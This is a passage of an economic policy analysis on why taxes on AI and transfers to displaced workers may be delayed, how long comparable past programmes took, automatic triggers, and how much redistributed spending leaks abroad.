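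A government that mistakes a permanent loss of wages for a recession will end its help too early. If it makes the opposite mistake, it will add a permanent tax and benefit to an economy that was about to recover by itself. After the inflation of 2021 and 2022, officials have some reason to wait for clearer evidence.

Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) found that 71% of US adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. But in a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, only 41% of employed adults were worried about losing their own job or some of their hours to AI.

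### Waiting for someone else to pay

Governments often put off reforms that nearly everyone considers necessary. Alesina and Drazen (1989), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, explained such delays as a war of attrition, a term from biology for a fight that ends when one animal gives up and leaves the prize to the other. Their example is a government whose debt keeps growing. Everyone agrees that taxes must rise, but the group that gives in first will pay more than half of the increase. Until one does, both groups suffer from inflation and the other damage that the deficit causes, and neither knows how badly the delay hurts the other. A group keeps waiting as long as:

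chance that the rival gives in × saving if it does > cost of waiting

A simplified version, without interest or growing debt, shows how long this can take. Suppose a reform costs 12. The group that gives in pays 9 and the other pays 3, so outlasting the rival saves 6. Delay costs each group between 1 and 4 a year, with all amounts equally likely, and each group knows only its own cost. A group that loses 2 a year will wait as long as it sees more than a one-in-three chance per year (2 ÷ 6) that its rival will give in. As time passes, each group learns that its rival isn't one of those that delay hurts most, and it becomes less hopeful of winning.

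| Yearly cost of delay to a group | Years it waits if the split is 9 and 3 | If the split is 7 and 5 | If the split is 6 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each group loses 2 a year and the 12 in dispute is split 9 and 3, the reform passes after 2.4 years. By then the two groups have lost a combined 9.7.

The delay depends on the groups not knowing each other's costs. If everyone knew which group suffered more, that group would give in at once. Anything that makes waiting more bearable, such as wages that rise automatically with prices, prolongs the delay. A group may eventually accept terms it rejected earlier. For example, Raymond Poincaré's successful programme to stabilise French finances in 1926 was much like the one that had failed in 1924.

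Alesina and Drazen wrote about deficits and inflation, but they expected the same behaviour over any policy that strongly affects who gets what. Extending their theory to AI taxes is an inference, and the theory applies only once people agree that a policy is needed, which many opponents of AI taxes still deny. A public stake in AI companies comes closest to meeting that condition. OpenAI, Sanders and the White House all favour some version of it but disagree about how much the owners should give up. Fortune (2026) reported in June that companies would donate shares under the voluntary version, and some industry sources put the donation at 1% to 5%. Sanders would require 50%. If the companies are worth $14 trillion, as estimates for his fund imply, the difference between 5% and 50% is $6.3 trillion, so both sides have a lot to gain by holding out.

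The delay could also be longer here than in the model, where waiting hurts both groups. AI companies pay no special tax while Congress argues, and displaced workers would bear most of the harm from waiting. Alesina and Drazen show that if delay hurts the poor most, the poor may end up with the larger share of the burden. By the same logic, unemployment benefits and government borrowing would protect people during the delay but also postpone the decision about who pays.

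Waiting harms the industry itself mainly through public hostility. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November's elections. If such votes start to limit where companies can build, they may prefer an early settlement.

### Voting without knowing who gains

Voters can reject a reform that would leave most of them better off, even if nobody lobbies against it. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, give an example that works as follows with 100 voters. A reform would bring 60 people a gain of 20 each and cost the other 40 people 20 each. Forty of the winners already work in the industry that will expand, so they know they will gain. The remaining 60 voters know that 20 of them will gain and 40 will lose, but not which ones. The expected result for each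 of them is:

(20 × 20 − 40 × 20) ÷ 60 = −6.7

All 60 vote against, and the reform fails by 60 votes to 40, although it would have made 60 people better off.

The voters in this example are rational and don't mind risk. Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that most of them come to regret, but they can repeal it once they see the results. A rejected reform produces no results, so the bias favours the status quo. Fernandez and Rodrik point to trade liberalisation in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments imposed it against the wishes of business, and business later became its firmest defender.

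How far this result applies to AI taxes depends on the tax, though this is again an inference. If a flat income tax funded a basic income, most people could tell from their current pay whether they would gain. An automation tax is closer to the example because few workers could know in advance how it would affect their own jobs. It would save some jobs but might eliminate others if employers moved abroad or raised their prices.

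Uncertainty about who will be displaced should have the opposite effect, since people who think they might lose their jobs have a reason to want insurance. But the gap between the 71% who expect fewer jobs and the 41% who worry about their own suggests that many Americans expect AI to take other people's jobs, though the two surveys asked different questions.

### The industry's money

Fernandez and Rodrik also describe a more familiar explanation for blocked reforms, which is that the few who benefit from current policy are well organised, while the many who lose from it leave the campaigning to others. A 3% levy on $50 billion of AI revenue would cost the companies $1.5 billion a year but raise only about $4 per US resident, so the companies have a much stronger reason to fight it than any resident has to campaign for it.

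AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections through super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited amounts on a campaign if they don't coordinate with the candidate. Stan cites a tracker that counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. That is about 5% of what the levy would cost in one year.

The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future, whose largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. They spent the most on Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million from the two networks for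 and against him, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. Stan's figures for the race total about $23 million, nearly two-thirds of it in support of Bores. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

The networks then became more cautious. As of late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge's sources attribute this to how unpopular the industry had become. The networks' largest effort in such a race, $4.8 million in support of a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, failed after her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

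This is weak evidence about taxes, because the two networks were fighting over regulation. Election results may also understate the money's influence. Sledge compares the networks to a cryptocurrency super PAC that built up a large fund and used it to punish hostile candidates. The existence of such a fund could discourage a legislator from sponsoring a tax without any spending or defeat appearing in the records. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election.

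### What voters support

Public opinion doesn't look like the main obstacle. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 69% of Americans, including 59% of Republicans, supported a law that would make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund when the question didn't mention Sanders. In a randomly chosen group told that the idea came from him, support was 64% overall and 48% among Republicans.

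Support for a tax depends on what the money would pay for. Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, found that 74% of voters would support taxing AI companies to fund job training and 74% to fund new jobs, but 59% to fund a universal basic income. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) gave respondents a short argument for and against each of 79 economic policies. After respondents read both, 61 of the policies had more supporters than opponents. Policies on jobs and training did significantly better than those on taxes or public ownership.

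People still prefer to work even when they imagine a world with little of it. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a poll in which 12,000 Americans considered a future where AI and robots do almost all paid jobs. They wanted companies to share the profits widely, but they preferred a guaranteed job to a basic income. Politicians could therefore find Casar's jobs programme easier to defend than a cash payment, even though cash needs less administration.

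These polls probably overstate how firm the support is. Some come from groups that campaign for such policies, and people can say yes to a pollster without giving anything up. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* describes a poll commissioned by the campaign group Working Families Power, in which even the least popular idea, taxing large companies that replace workers with AI, had 69% support. People are more selective when they choose from a list. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 39.9% chose a tax on AI companies and data centres that would pay everyone a dividend, slightly more than the 37.3% who chose free retraining.

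Fear of automation doesn't necessarily make people want more redistribution. *Automation and the Welfare State* (Thewissen and Rueda, 2019) found that Europeans in jobs more exposed to automation favoured redistribution more. But those workers may differ from others in other ways, so experiments are a better test. In three experiments reported in *No Rage Against the Machines* (Zhang, 2019), American workers read about automation's effect on jobs. The information convinced them that the threat was real but didn't change their views on welfare policy.

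Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, had people read about layoffs with different causes, including new technology. The stories made respondents want the government to act, but mostly by restricting trade. Only stories about layoffs caused by bad management increased support for payments to the workers. The study predates ChatGPT, and reading about layoffs is much milder than living through them. Still, the results suggest that displaced workers might demand tariffs or a ban on data centres before they demand a dividend.

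### The votes in Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will control them from January 2027. They have 56 Senate seats, counting two independents. *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats* (Stevenson, 2026) cites an estimate that they will finish with 259 of the 435 House seats. President Trump can veto what they pass until January 2029.

| Route | Votes needed | Republicans needed if all Democrats agree |
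|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill in the Senate | 60 to end debate | 4 senators |
| Budget reconciliation | 51 in the Senate | None |
| Overriding a veto | 67 senators and 290 representatives | 11 senators and 31 representatives |

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate because senators can block them by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster. In *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, Mesa (2026) expects the 60-vote rule to survive for now because the Democrats kept a leader who won't commit to abolishing it. An AI tax could avoid the filibuster through reconciliation, a special procedure for tax and spending bills, though the rules strictly limit what such a bill can contain. Democrats could pass it even if five of their senators voted against it, a margin that may matter because several of their new senators come from states that usually vote Republican.

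Trump would still have to sign the bill. The political scientist Sarah Binder told Stevenson that reconciliation would probably be "a messaging tool, not a legislative tool". A tax that Trump opposes is therefore unlikely to become law before 2029. A public stake based on donated shares could come sooner, because he has spoken in favour of the idea. However, Fortune reports that the administration would probably need Congress's authority to hold the shares.

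Research on past reforms also suggests that 2029 would be a more promising time. *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) used the war-of-attrition model to study when countries brought large deficits and inflation under control. Countries were more likely to do so in a crisis, at the start of a new government's term, and when one party controlled the government with a large majority. A crisis could come at any time, but the United States can't meet the other two conditions before the next presidential election.

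### Delivering the money

A new tax takes time to collect because the tax authority has to define who owes it, register those companies and obtain information it may not have. Changing the rate of an existing profit tax is quickest because companies already calculate their taxable profit. Taxes on AI revenue, tokens or shares would need new rules first, so the taxes aimed most precisely at AI tend to be the slowest to start.

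A government can borrow to make payments before the tax revenue arrives, but it also has to know whom to pay. For a universal payment, it needs an up-to-date list of everyone's bank account or address, and the poorest people are often missing from tax records because they don't have to file a return. For a payment to workers displaced by AI, it has to decide whether AI caused each person's job loss. No federal system records why people lose their jobs, and employers and workers would often disagree about the reason.

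Existing benefit systems suit only some of the people who might need help. A May commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that US social insurance was designed for factory workers who spent decades with one employer and needed support only for short interruptions. This system offers little to gig and contract workers, or to people who need a long time to retrain. Unemployment insurance also generally requires recent earnings, so it excludes graduates who never found a first job. Researchers have seen some of the clearest signs of AI's effects in this group.

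Old computer systems also limit which policies governments can choose. When Congress raised unemployment benefits in 2020, it added a flat $600 a week because many states' systems couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's former pay, so some people received more than they had earned at work. Wage insurance of the kind Anthropic suggests would need that sort of calculation for both the old job and the new one.

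### Whether delay weakens workers

Delay could also make later action harder. Workers have leverage over governments and employers because they pay taxes, staff public services and can go on strike. If AI takes over much of their work, workers will lose some of this leverage, and in ten years they might not be able to get terms they could obtain today.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain why a promise to share wealth may not solve this problem. Nineteenth-century European elites threatened by unrest could make such a promise, but they would have had little reason to keep it once the unrest died down. Extending the vote was more credible because it gave poorer people lasting power over taxes. AI could create a similar difficulty. Suppose workers can cost owners 20 a year by striking, and owners promise them 10 a year to prevent it. If automation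 later reduces the damage of a strike to 5, owners save 5 a year by breaking their promise.

By this reasoning, a plan to consider new taxes only after unemployment passes its historical peak postpones the decision until workers are weakest. Shares that citizens already own, or a trigger already in law, would be harder to withdraw. The argument is also in tension with the finding that reforms tend to happen in a crisis, because the crisis that leads legislators to act might also have removed most of the workers' leverage.

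Several authors extend the argument from bargaining to democracy. Bell and Korinek (2023), in *AI's Economic Peril*, warn of a cycle in which AI-driven inequality weakens democracy, and weaker democracy allows inequality to grow further. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states serve their citizens partly because they need their taxes, labour and military service. A state that got all of these from AI could gradually come to neglect its citizens' interests, even without a coup or a deliberate plan.

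*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI's effect on governments to the resource curse, the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their people because their revenue doesn't depend on them. A government that can't tax AI still needs revenue from its workers' wages and spending. Taxing AI successfully would give it the money to support displaced workers, but might also give it less reason to, because it would depend on them less. Paying the revenue directly to citizens might reduce this danger, because they would notice and resist any attempt to stop the payments. Alaska's oil-funded dividend has survived since 1982, but Alaskans also have jobs and a democratic government, which may have helped protect it.

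Displaced workers would still have votes, however, and a group can have political power without working. The largest US federal programme pays pensions to retired people, and politicians of both parties promise to protect it. Younger displaced workers might do less well, because pensioners paid contributions for decades and vote in large numbers. But displaced workers would also be a large group with a shared interest.

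*A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) argues that rising inequality should make voters choose more redistribution. Suppose the average income is 80 and the middle voter earns 60. A 10% tax paid out equally costs that voter 6 and returns 8, a gain of 2. If AI raises the average to 88 and reduces the middle voter's income to 55, the gain from the same tax rises to 3.3. The US record gives this prediction little support. The labour share has fallen by about 11 points since 2000, and Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% over the same period. Voters showed in the 2026 midterms that they can defeat candidates backed by AI money, which is more encouraging for the prediction, but they blocked data centres and did not vote on transfers.

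Owners might also support transfers for their own benefit, because their companies need customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* shows that no single company gains much by paying its former workers to shop, but companies could lobby together for a tax that applied to all of them. Whether they would gain depends on the kind of tax. In Fornaro and Wolf's model of a slump, owners end up with 40 whether or not a tax on capital income pays for a transfer, so they have no reason to ask for that tax. If a fixed charge on owners paid for the transfer instead, they would end up with about 45.

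This shared interest would disappear if owners stopped depending on household spending. This could happen in Korinek and Lockwood's later stage, when companies could grow by selling to one another. Households would still have their votes and any claims they already owned, but little economic leverage.

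## How long have comparable measures taken, and can the delay be shortened?

The US government began paying money into people's bank accounts in spring 2020, 28 days after it declared a national emergency. It sent out the first monthly Social Security benefit more than ten years after the stock market crash of 1929. Most other measures that resemble a transfer of AI income also took years.

| Episode | When the need or opportunity arose | Law | First payment | Delay |
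|---|---|---|---|---|
| British industrialisation | 1840s at the latest | 1908 (state pension) | January 1909 | About 65 years |
| US Social Security | October 1929 | August 1935 | January 1940 (monthly benefits) | 10 years |
| US workers who lost jobs to Chinese imports | Early 2000s | 1962 | Already running | None, but the aid was tiny |
| US pandemic payments | 13 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 10 April 2020 | 28 days |
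| Monthly US child credit | Long-standing child poverty | 11 March 2021 | 15 July 2021 | Four months from the law |
| Alaska's dividend | 1969 (oil lease sale) | 1976 (fund), 1980 and 1982 (dividend) | June 1982 | 13 years |

### Responses that took years

British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. These figures come from the economic historian Robert Allen, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is the US economy having an Engels pause* (2019). Allen called the period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described English workers' conditions in 1844. According to Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009), the profit rate doubled, and wages began to keep pace with productivity only after the middle of the nineteenth century. The economy didn't run short of buyers, because in Allen's account owners invested savings from their growing income.

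Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disputes that income moved from workers to owners. Wages lagged output in terms of what they could buy, but relative to the prices of the goods workers produced, they grew about as fast as productivity, so the labour share changed little. In a working-paper version, Crafts concluded that economists who want an example of technology seriously reducing labour's share "must look elsewhere". Whether or not income shifted to owners, living standards improved very slowly for two generations.

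Parliament did little to help, and few industrial workers could vote before 1867. It made poor relief harsher in 1834, and by the time it created a state pension in 1908, wages had been growing with productivity for half a century. Britain is therefore better evidence that a government can ignore such a problem than of how long a response takes.

The United States acted faster in the 1930s. Franklin Roosevelt appointed a committee in June 1934 and signed the Social Security Act 14 months later, according to the Social Security Administration. In *The Roots of Social Security*, Perkins (1962), his labour secretary, recalled that officials had studied social insurance in earlier slumps, but "before the report got written and filed, the crisis was over". She thought only a shock as frightening as the Depression could have produced the act. It also mattered that old people had votes. Many of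 them backed the Townsend Plan, which promised $200 a month to everyone aged 60 or over, about twice what the average worker earned.

The programme's design caused most of the remaining delay. Roosevelt insisted that payroll taxes pay for the benefits (DeWitt 2010). The taxes began in January 1937, and monthly benefits were due to follow in 1942, but Congress brought them forward to January 1940. In the meantime, the programme paid lump sums to people who turned 65 and to the estates of workers who died, but these came to only $26 million in three years. Collecting taxes before paying benefits builds up a reserve, but it is the wrong order for an economy short of buyers.

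The same act also gave states money for means-tested old-age pensions, which 30 states already had in some form. As late as 1950, more old people received these pensions than Social Security retirement benefits.

### An early law that replaced little of the loss

Help for US workers who lost their jobs to imports had the opposite problem, because it became law decades before the shock but paid very little. Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 (United Steelworkers, *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination*, 2024). China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its exports eliminated 1.5 to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007.

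Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013) compared places more and less exposed to Chinese competition. For each extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade, annual wage income fell by $549 per working-age adult, while government transfers rose by $58 per resident. If about 65% of residents are of working age, the extra transfers come to $89 per working-age adult, or roughly a sixth of the lost wages.

| Transfer | Rise per resident |
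|---|---|
| Medical benefits | $18.27 |
| Retirement benefits | $10.00 |
| Disability insurance | $8.40 |
| Federal income assistance | $7.20 |
| Education and training assistance | $3.71 |
| Unemployment benefits | $3.42 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | $0.23 |
| *All transfers, including others* | *$57.73* |

Some of these estimates are imprecise, but the programme meant for these workers clearly paid out almost nothing. Disability insurance paid out over 30 times as much, and Autor and colleagues estimate that about one in ten people who lost work went on to receive it.

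The losses also lasted much longer than economists had expected. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025), in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, found that by 2013 the affected places had as many jobs as they would have had without the shock. But most of the new jobs were in services, many of them badly paid, and they went largely to young people and immigrants. Few of the original manufacturing workers moved away or changed sector. Most stayed in manufacturing until they retired, and their earnings grew more slowly.

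Trade Adjustment Assistance stopped accepting new groups of workers on 1 July 2022, when its legal authority ran out (Congressional Research Service, 2025). A bill to revive it, the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act*, has been in a House committee since March (LegiScan, 2026).

### Payments within a month

The US pandemic payments show how quickly a government can distribute money. GAO's *Stimulus Checks*, a summary by Congress's audit office, dates the national emergency to 13 March 2020, the law to 27 March and the first payments to 10 April. In 2008 the tax agency took 75 days after the law passed to start a similar round of payments, according to the IRS's *A message from the Commissioner* (2020). By 5 June 2020 the agency had made nearly 159 million pandemic payments, three-quarters of them by direct deposit (Congressional Research Service, 2020). It already had tax returns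 for most households. The government borrowed the money, so it didn't have to design and collect a new tax first.

Delivery became faster with practice. It took almost four months to send out 90% of the first round of payments but less than three weeks for the second (Brookings, 2021). The second round began two days after its law was enacted, and the third began six days after. Congress didn't decide any faster, since it passed the second law nine months after the first. One in 20 eligible people still had no first payment after six months, and people who don't file tax returns were especially hard to reach.

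The law that authorised the third round also expanded the child tax credit, but only for one year (Congressional Research Service, *The Expanded Child Tax Credit for 2021*, 2021). Families received half of it in monthly payments from July to December 2021. According to WHYY's *The expanded child tax credit briefly slashed child poverty*, the payments reached more than 61 million children.

Supporters hoped the expanded child tax credit would be too popular for Congress to end, the Los Angeles Times (2023) reported, and child poverty fell by 46% to its lowest recorded level. But Congress deadlocked and the payments stopped. Child poverty rose again, and Democrats left the credit out of their main economic bill in 2022, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Why Congress Should Restore The Expanded Child Tax Credit*. If the law had set no end date, the same deadlock would have kept the payments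 going.

### Sharing new wealth in Alaska

Alaska took 13 years to share out its oil money, even though it was distributing a gain rather than replacing a loss. A sale of oil leases in 1969 brought the state $900 million, which it spent on infrastructure and social programmes. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976, while a pipeline was under construction, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *A Legacy of Stewardship for Generations*. The amendment required at least a quarter of the state's income from mineral leases and royalties to go into a fund, whose principal legislators could invest but not spend.

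The Alaska Permanent Fund received its first deposit in 1977. Legislators then debated for four years whether it should be an investment fund or a development bank. In 1980 they approved a dividend that paid long-standing residents more, but the US Supreme Court ruled it unconstitutional in 1982. The legislature replaced it with an equal payment, and the first cheques, for $1,000 each, went out on 14 June 1982, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*.

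### Whether AI job losses would look like an emergency

The fastest response in this history followed a shock that was sudden, visible and widespread. Job losses from Chinese imports built up over years in particular towns, and the workers affected got little help. But six episodes are too few to separate the effect of suddenness from other causes. The Depression was also sudden, visible and widespread, yet Social Security took nearly six years to become law, partly because the government that enacted it didn't take office until 1933.

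Natural disasters provide a better test of visibility. Eisensee and Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, studied the US response to about 5,000 disasters between 1968 and 2002. The chance of US relief depended on whether a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games. The Olympics don't affect how much help people need, so news coverage itself probably influences relief.

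Slow disasters get much less coverage. According to a summary of the study on Marginal Revolution (2017), a food shortage has to kill nearly 40,000 people to have the same chance of appearing on US television news as a volcano that kills one. Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar pattern in 135 million news articles published since 2016, where earthquakes, accidents and wildfires received more attention than droughts and floods. Disaster relief is much less controversial than a tax on an industry, so visibility alone might do less to advance AI policy.

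AI's abilities seem to be growing steadily across many kinds of work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found little sign of sudden jumps confined to a few kinds of task. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, leading models will do most text-based tasks to a minimally acceptable standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

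Even if AI improves steadily, the job losses it causes may bunch in recessions, as losses of routine work did. If they instead kept pace with the technology, they would build up gradually, like the losses from Chinese imports, but would affect office workers in almost every city. More voters would be affected than when imports hit factory towns, but there might be no single month when the losses became an emergency.

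### What two years of delay would cost

Suppose wage income falls by 1% of GDP a year, and a programme that replaces all the lost wages starts after a delay. The loss begins at zero and grows steadily, so the wages lost before the first payment are:

total loss = ½ × yearly fall × (years of delay)²

With a two-year delay, households lose 0.5% of GDP in the first year and 1.5% in the second, or 2% of a year's GDP in total. In today's US economy of about $32 trillion, that is $640 billion, or $2,400 per adult.

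| Delay | Wages lost before the first payment (share of a year's GDP) | US equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.003% | $1 billion |
| 1 year | 0.5% | $160 billion |
| 2 years | 2% | $640 billion |
| 4 years | 8% | $2.6 trillion |
| 10 years | 50% | $16 trillion |

Doubling the delay quadruples the loss, so each additional year adds more to the loss than the last. A programme that started on time but always based its payments on wage losses from two years earlier would fall short by 2% of GDP every year while wages kept falling. Over ten years, the shortfall would total 18% of a year's GDP.

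Household spending falls by less, about 1.2% of a year's GDP if workers spend 90% of each unit of income and owners 30%. Whether output also falls depends mainly on the central bank. If it kept interest rates fixed and the labour share fell from 60% to 58% over the two years, Fornaro and Wolf's formula implies a loss of output worth nearly 5% of a year's GDP. A government could later compensate people for lost wages but couldn't recover the lost output.

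Acting early also has a cost. Autor and colleagues use a typical estimate that raising a dollar in tax costs the economy about 40 cents, because people change their behaviour to avoid the tax, so a transfer of 2% of GDP would cost 0.8% of GDP. If waiting risks a one-off loss of about 5% of GDP, starting the transfer early is worthwhile when the chance of that loss is more than about one in six. If the central bank could keep everyone employed, there would be no lost output to prevent, and the only reason to start early would be to protect people who lost pay.

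### Payments that start automatically

Legislators who disagree about what AI will do can still agree on what should happen if it displaces many workers. Rich countries already have automatic stabilisers, taxes and benefits that respond to a downturn without a new law. When people lose their jobs, their income tax falls and they can claim unemployment benefit straight away. The simplest reform would be to make unemployment benefit last longer whenever unemployment is high, as Anthropic suggests. But experience with Chinese imports suggests the existing stabilisers replace only a small part of a lasting loss of income.

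A trigger can start a larger programme. The best known is the Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 to start payments to households early in a recession. Payments would begin when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. Averaging reduces the effect of sampling errors, which can move the monthly rate by about 0.2 points.

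The rule compares unemployment with its level over the past year, so it can detect a sudden rise but miss a slow one. The following times assume a steady rise in unemployment from today's 4.0%.

| Rise in unemployment | Sahm rule | Above 5.5% for two quarters | 10% unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points a year | 3 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 1 point a year | 7 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| 0.3 points a year | Never | 5½ years | 20 years |

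Senator Schatz's draft bill uses the rule of 5.5% for two quarters, and Anthropic's second tier would begin at roughly 10%. A law could combine the Sahm rule, to catch sudden shocks, with a fixed level such as 5.5%, to catch slow ones.

Neither would account for people who give up looking for work. If enough people did, unemployment could fall, as it did in November 2026, and stop a payment that displaced workers still needed. A trigger based on the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have jobs would avoid this problem and be less affected by retirement.

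A trigger could also use the labour share, which can fall without layoffs. But the labour share was falling long before generative AI, and a law that started payments at a record low would already be paying out, despite low unemployment. Requiring rising unemployment as well would prevent that, but would delay help if pay fell before jobs did.

### False alarms

A lower threshold brings help sooner but also triggers it more often when it isn't needed. In July 2024 the three-month average of US unemployment was 0.53 points above its low, enough to meet the Sahm rule, but no recession followed. Sahm thought at the time that the rule might overstate the danger, because immigration was adding people to the labour force faster than they could find work.

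She originally proposed first-year payments of about 0.7% of GDP. A law based on that proposal would have sent out roughly $200 billion in 2024, when the economy was still growing. At the rate Hazell and Hobler estimated from the Georgia elections, this would have raised prices by a little over 0.1%. A mistake of that size is tolerable, but a mistaken payment ten times as large would not be. Payments could instead start small and grow only while the indicator stayed above its threshold, which would limit the harm from a false alarm without delaying the first payment.

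### Whether a later legislature would keep the rule

One Congress can't prevent the next from repealing its laws. The 1935 Social Security Act scheduled four payroll tax increases that would have raised the combined rate for workers and employers from 2% to 6% by 1949. DeWitt counts eight acts that froze the rate, which was still 2% at the end of 1949. Congress initially froze it because the wartime boom had filled the programme's reserve. After each freeze, Congress expected the normal schedule to resume at the next step, but then froze the rate again.

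Automatic increases in benefits have lasted better. Social Security had none at first. Congress left benefits unchanged between 1940 and 1950 while prices rose by about 70%, then raised them by an average of 77% all at once. Since 1975 benefits have risen automatically with prices. This contrast suggests that if a law triggered both a payment to households and a tax on AI companies, legislators would be more likely to cancel the tax than the payment, and the government would have to borrow to fund the payment.

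Governments can also cut payments when money runs short. Alaska set its dividend by a legal formula from 1983 to 2015. In 2016 the governor vetoed half the money for it, which reduced the payment to $1,022, and politicians have decided the amount every year since, according to Commonwealth North's *Permanent fund has been permanent for 50 years* (2026). The fund's principal has more protection, because spending it would require another constitutional amendment and a public vote.

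### Preparing before the forecast is settled

Governments could build the payment system now, starting with a list of whom to pay. In 2022, GAO recommended that the Treasury and the tax agency update their estimate of how many people are eligible for payments like those made during the pandemic, to improve outreach. A small annual payment to everyone would test the system and show who was missing from the list. This preparation would be useful in any emergency, so the case for it doesn't depend on a view about AI. But it can shorten only the last stage of the delay, which took two weeks in 2020.

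A public fund can also start before anyone agrees on how large it should become. Alaska's first deposit was $734,000, and by April 2026 the fund held more than $89.3 billion. Because its income is a fixed share of mineral revenue, deposits grew with the industry and legislators didn't need to predict how much oil there would be. A fund that received a fixed share of AI revenue or company stock would work the same way. Sceptics would risk little by agreeing to it, since it would stay small if AI made less money than expected.

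But such a fund would be slow to help displaced workers. If the government put in 0.1% of GDP a year and earned 5%, the fund would be worth about 1.3% of GDP after ten years, ignoring economic growth. Paying out 5% of that would give each US adult about $75 a year. If total wages had fallen by 1% of GDP each year, the average adult would by then be losing close to $12,000 a year.

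## How much of the redistributed money would be spent abroad?

Households spend part of any transfer on imports, which supports production in other countries. This demand leakage makes the transfer less effective at raising output at home, especially in small countries that trade a lot.

### The multiplier in an open economy

When a government buys 1 of domestic products, the people who earn that money spend some of it in turn, so output can rise by more than 1. The total rise is called the multiplier:

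multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − c × (1 − t) + m)

Here c is the marginal propensity to consume, t is the share of extra income that goes in tax, and m is the share of extra income that goes on imports. Suppose c is 0.8 and t is 0.25. Out of each extra unit of income, people then keep 0.75 and spend 0.6. The multiplier is 2.5 without imports, 2.0 if m is 0.1 and 1.25 if m is 0.4. The formula assumes that there are idle workers and equipment, and that the central bank does not change interest rates.

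A transfer funded by a tax on owners raises output by less, because owners cut their own spending. At the earlier rates of 90% for workers and 30% for owners, a transfer of 10 adds only 6 to spending. Households also immediately spend part of that 6 on imports, whereas the government purchase in the formula goes entirely to domestic producers. If people spend 0.6 of each unit of income, including 0.1 on imports, a sixth of their spending goes abroad. If they spend 0.4 on imports, two-thirds does.

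| Share of extra income spent on imports (m) | Multiplier | Part of the 6 spent at home | Total rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 6 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 2 | 2.5 |

The table assumes that workers and owners spend the same share of their money on imports. If imports made up 20% of workers' spending and 50% of owners' spending, because owners travel more and buy foreign luxuries, the tax would reduce imports nearly as much as the transfer raised them. Workers would spend 7.2 more at home and owners 1.5 less, so 5.7 of the 6 would stay in the country. Similarly, in *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a model of a local economy, a larger wage bill raises local sales only if workers spend a larger share of their income locally than owners do.

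Leakage doesn't by itself increase the transfer needed to reverse a shift of income. If automation moves 10 units of income from workers to owners, some of the spending workers cut would have gone to imports. Moving the 10 units back restores domestic sales, however open the economy is. A government needs a larger transfer when demand has fallen for another reason, such as lower exports or payments to foreign AI suppliers.

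### Which spending leaks most

A country of five million people imports a large part of the cars, phones and medicines its residents buy because it makes few of them. The United States makes a larger share of what it consumes, so money that Ohio residents spend on goods from outside the state often goes to another state, such as Michigan, rather than abroad.

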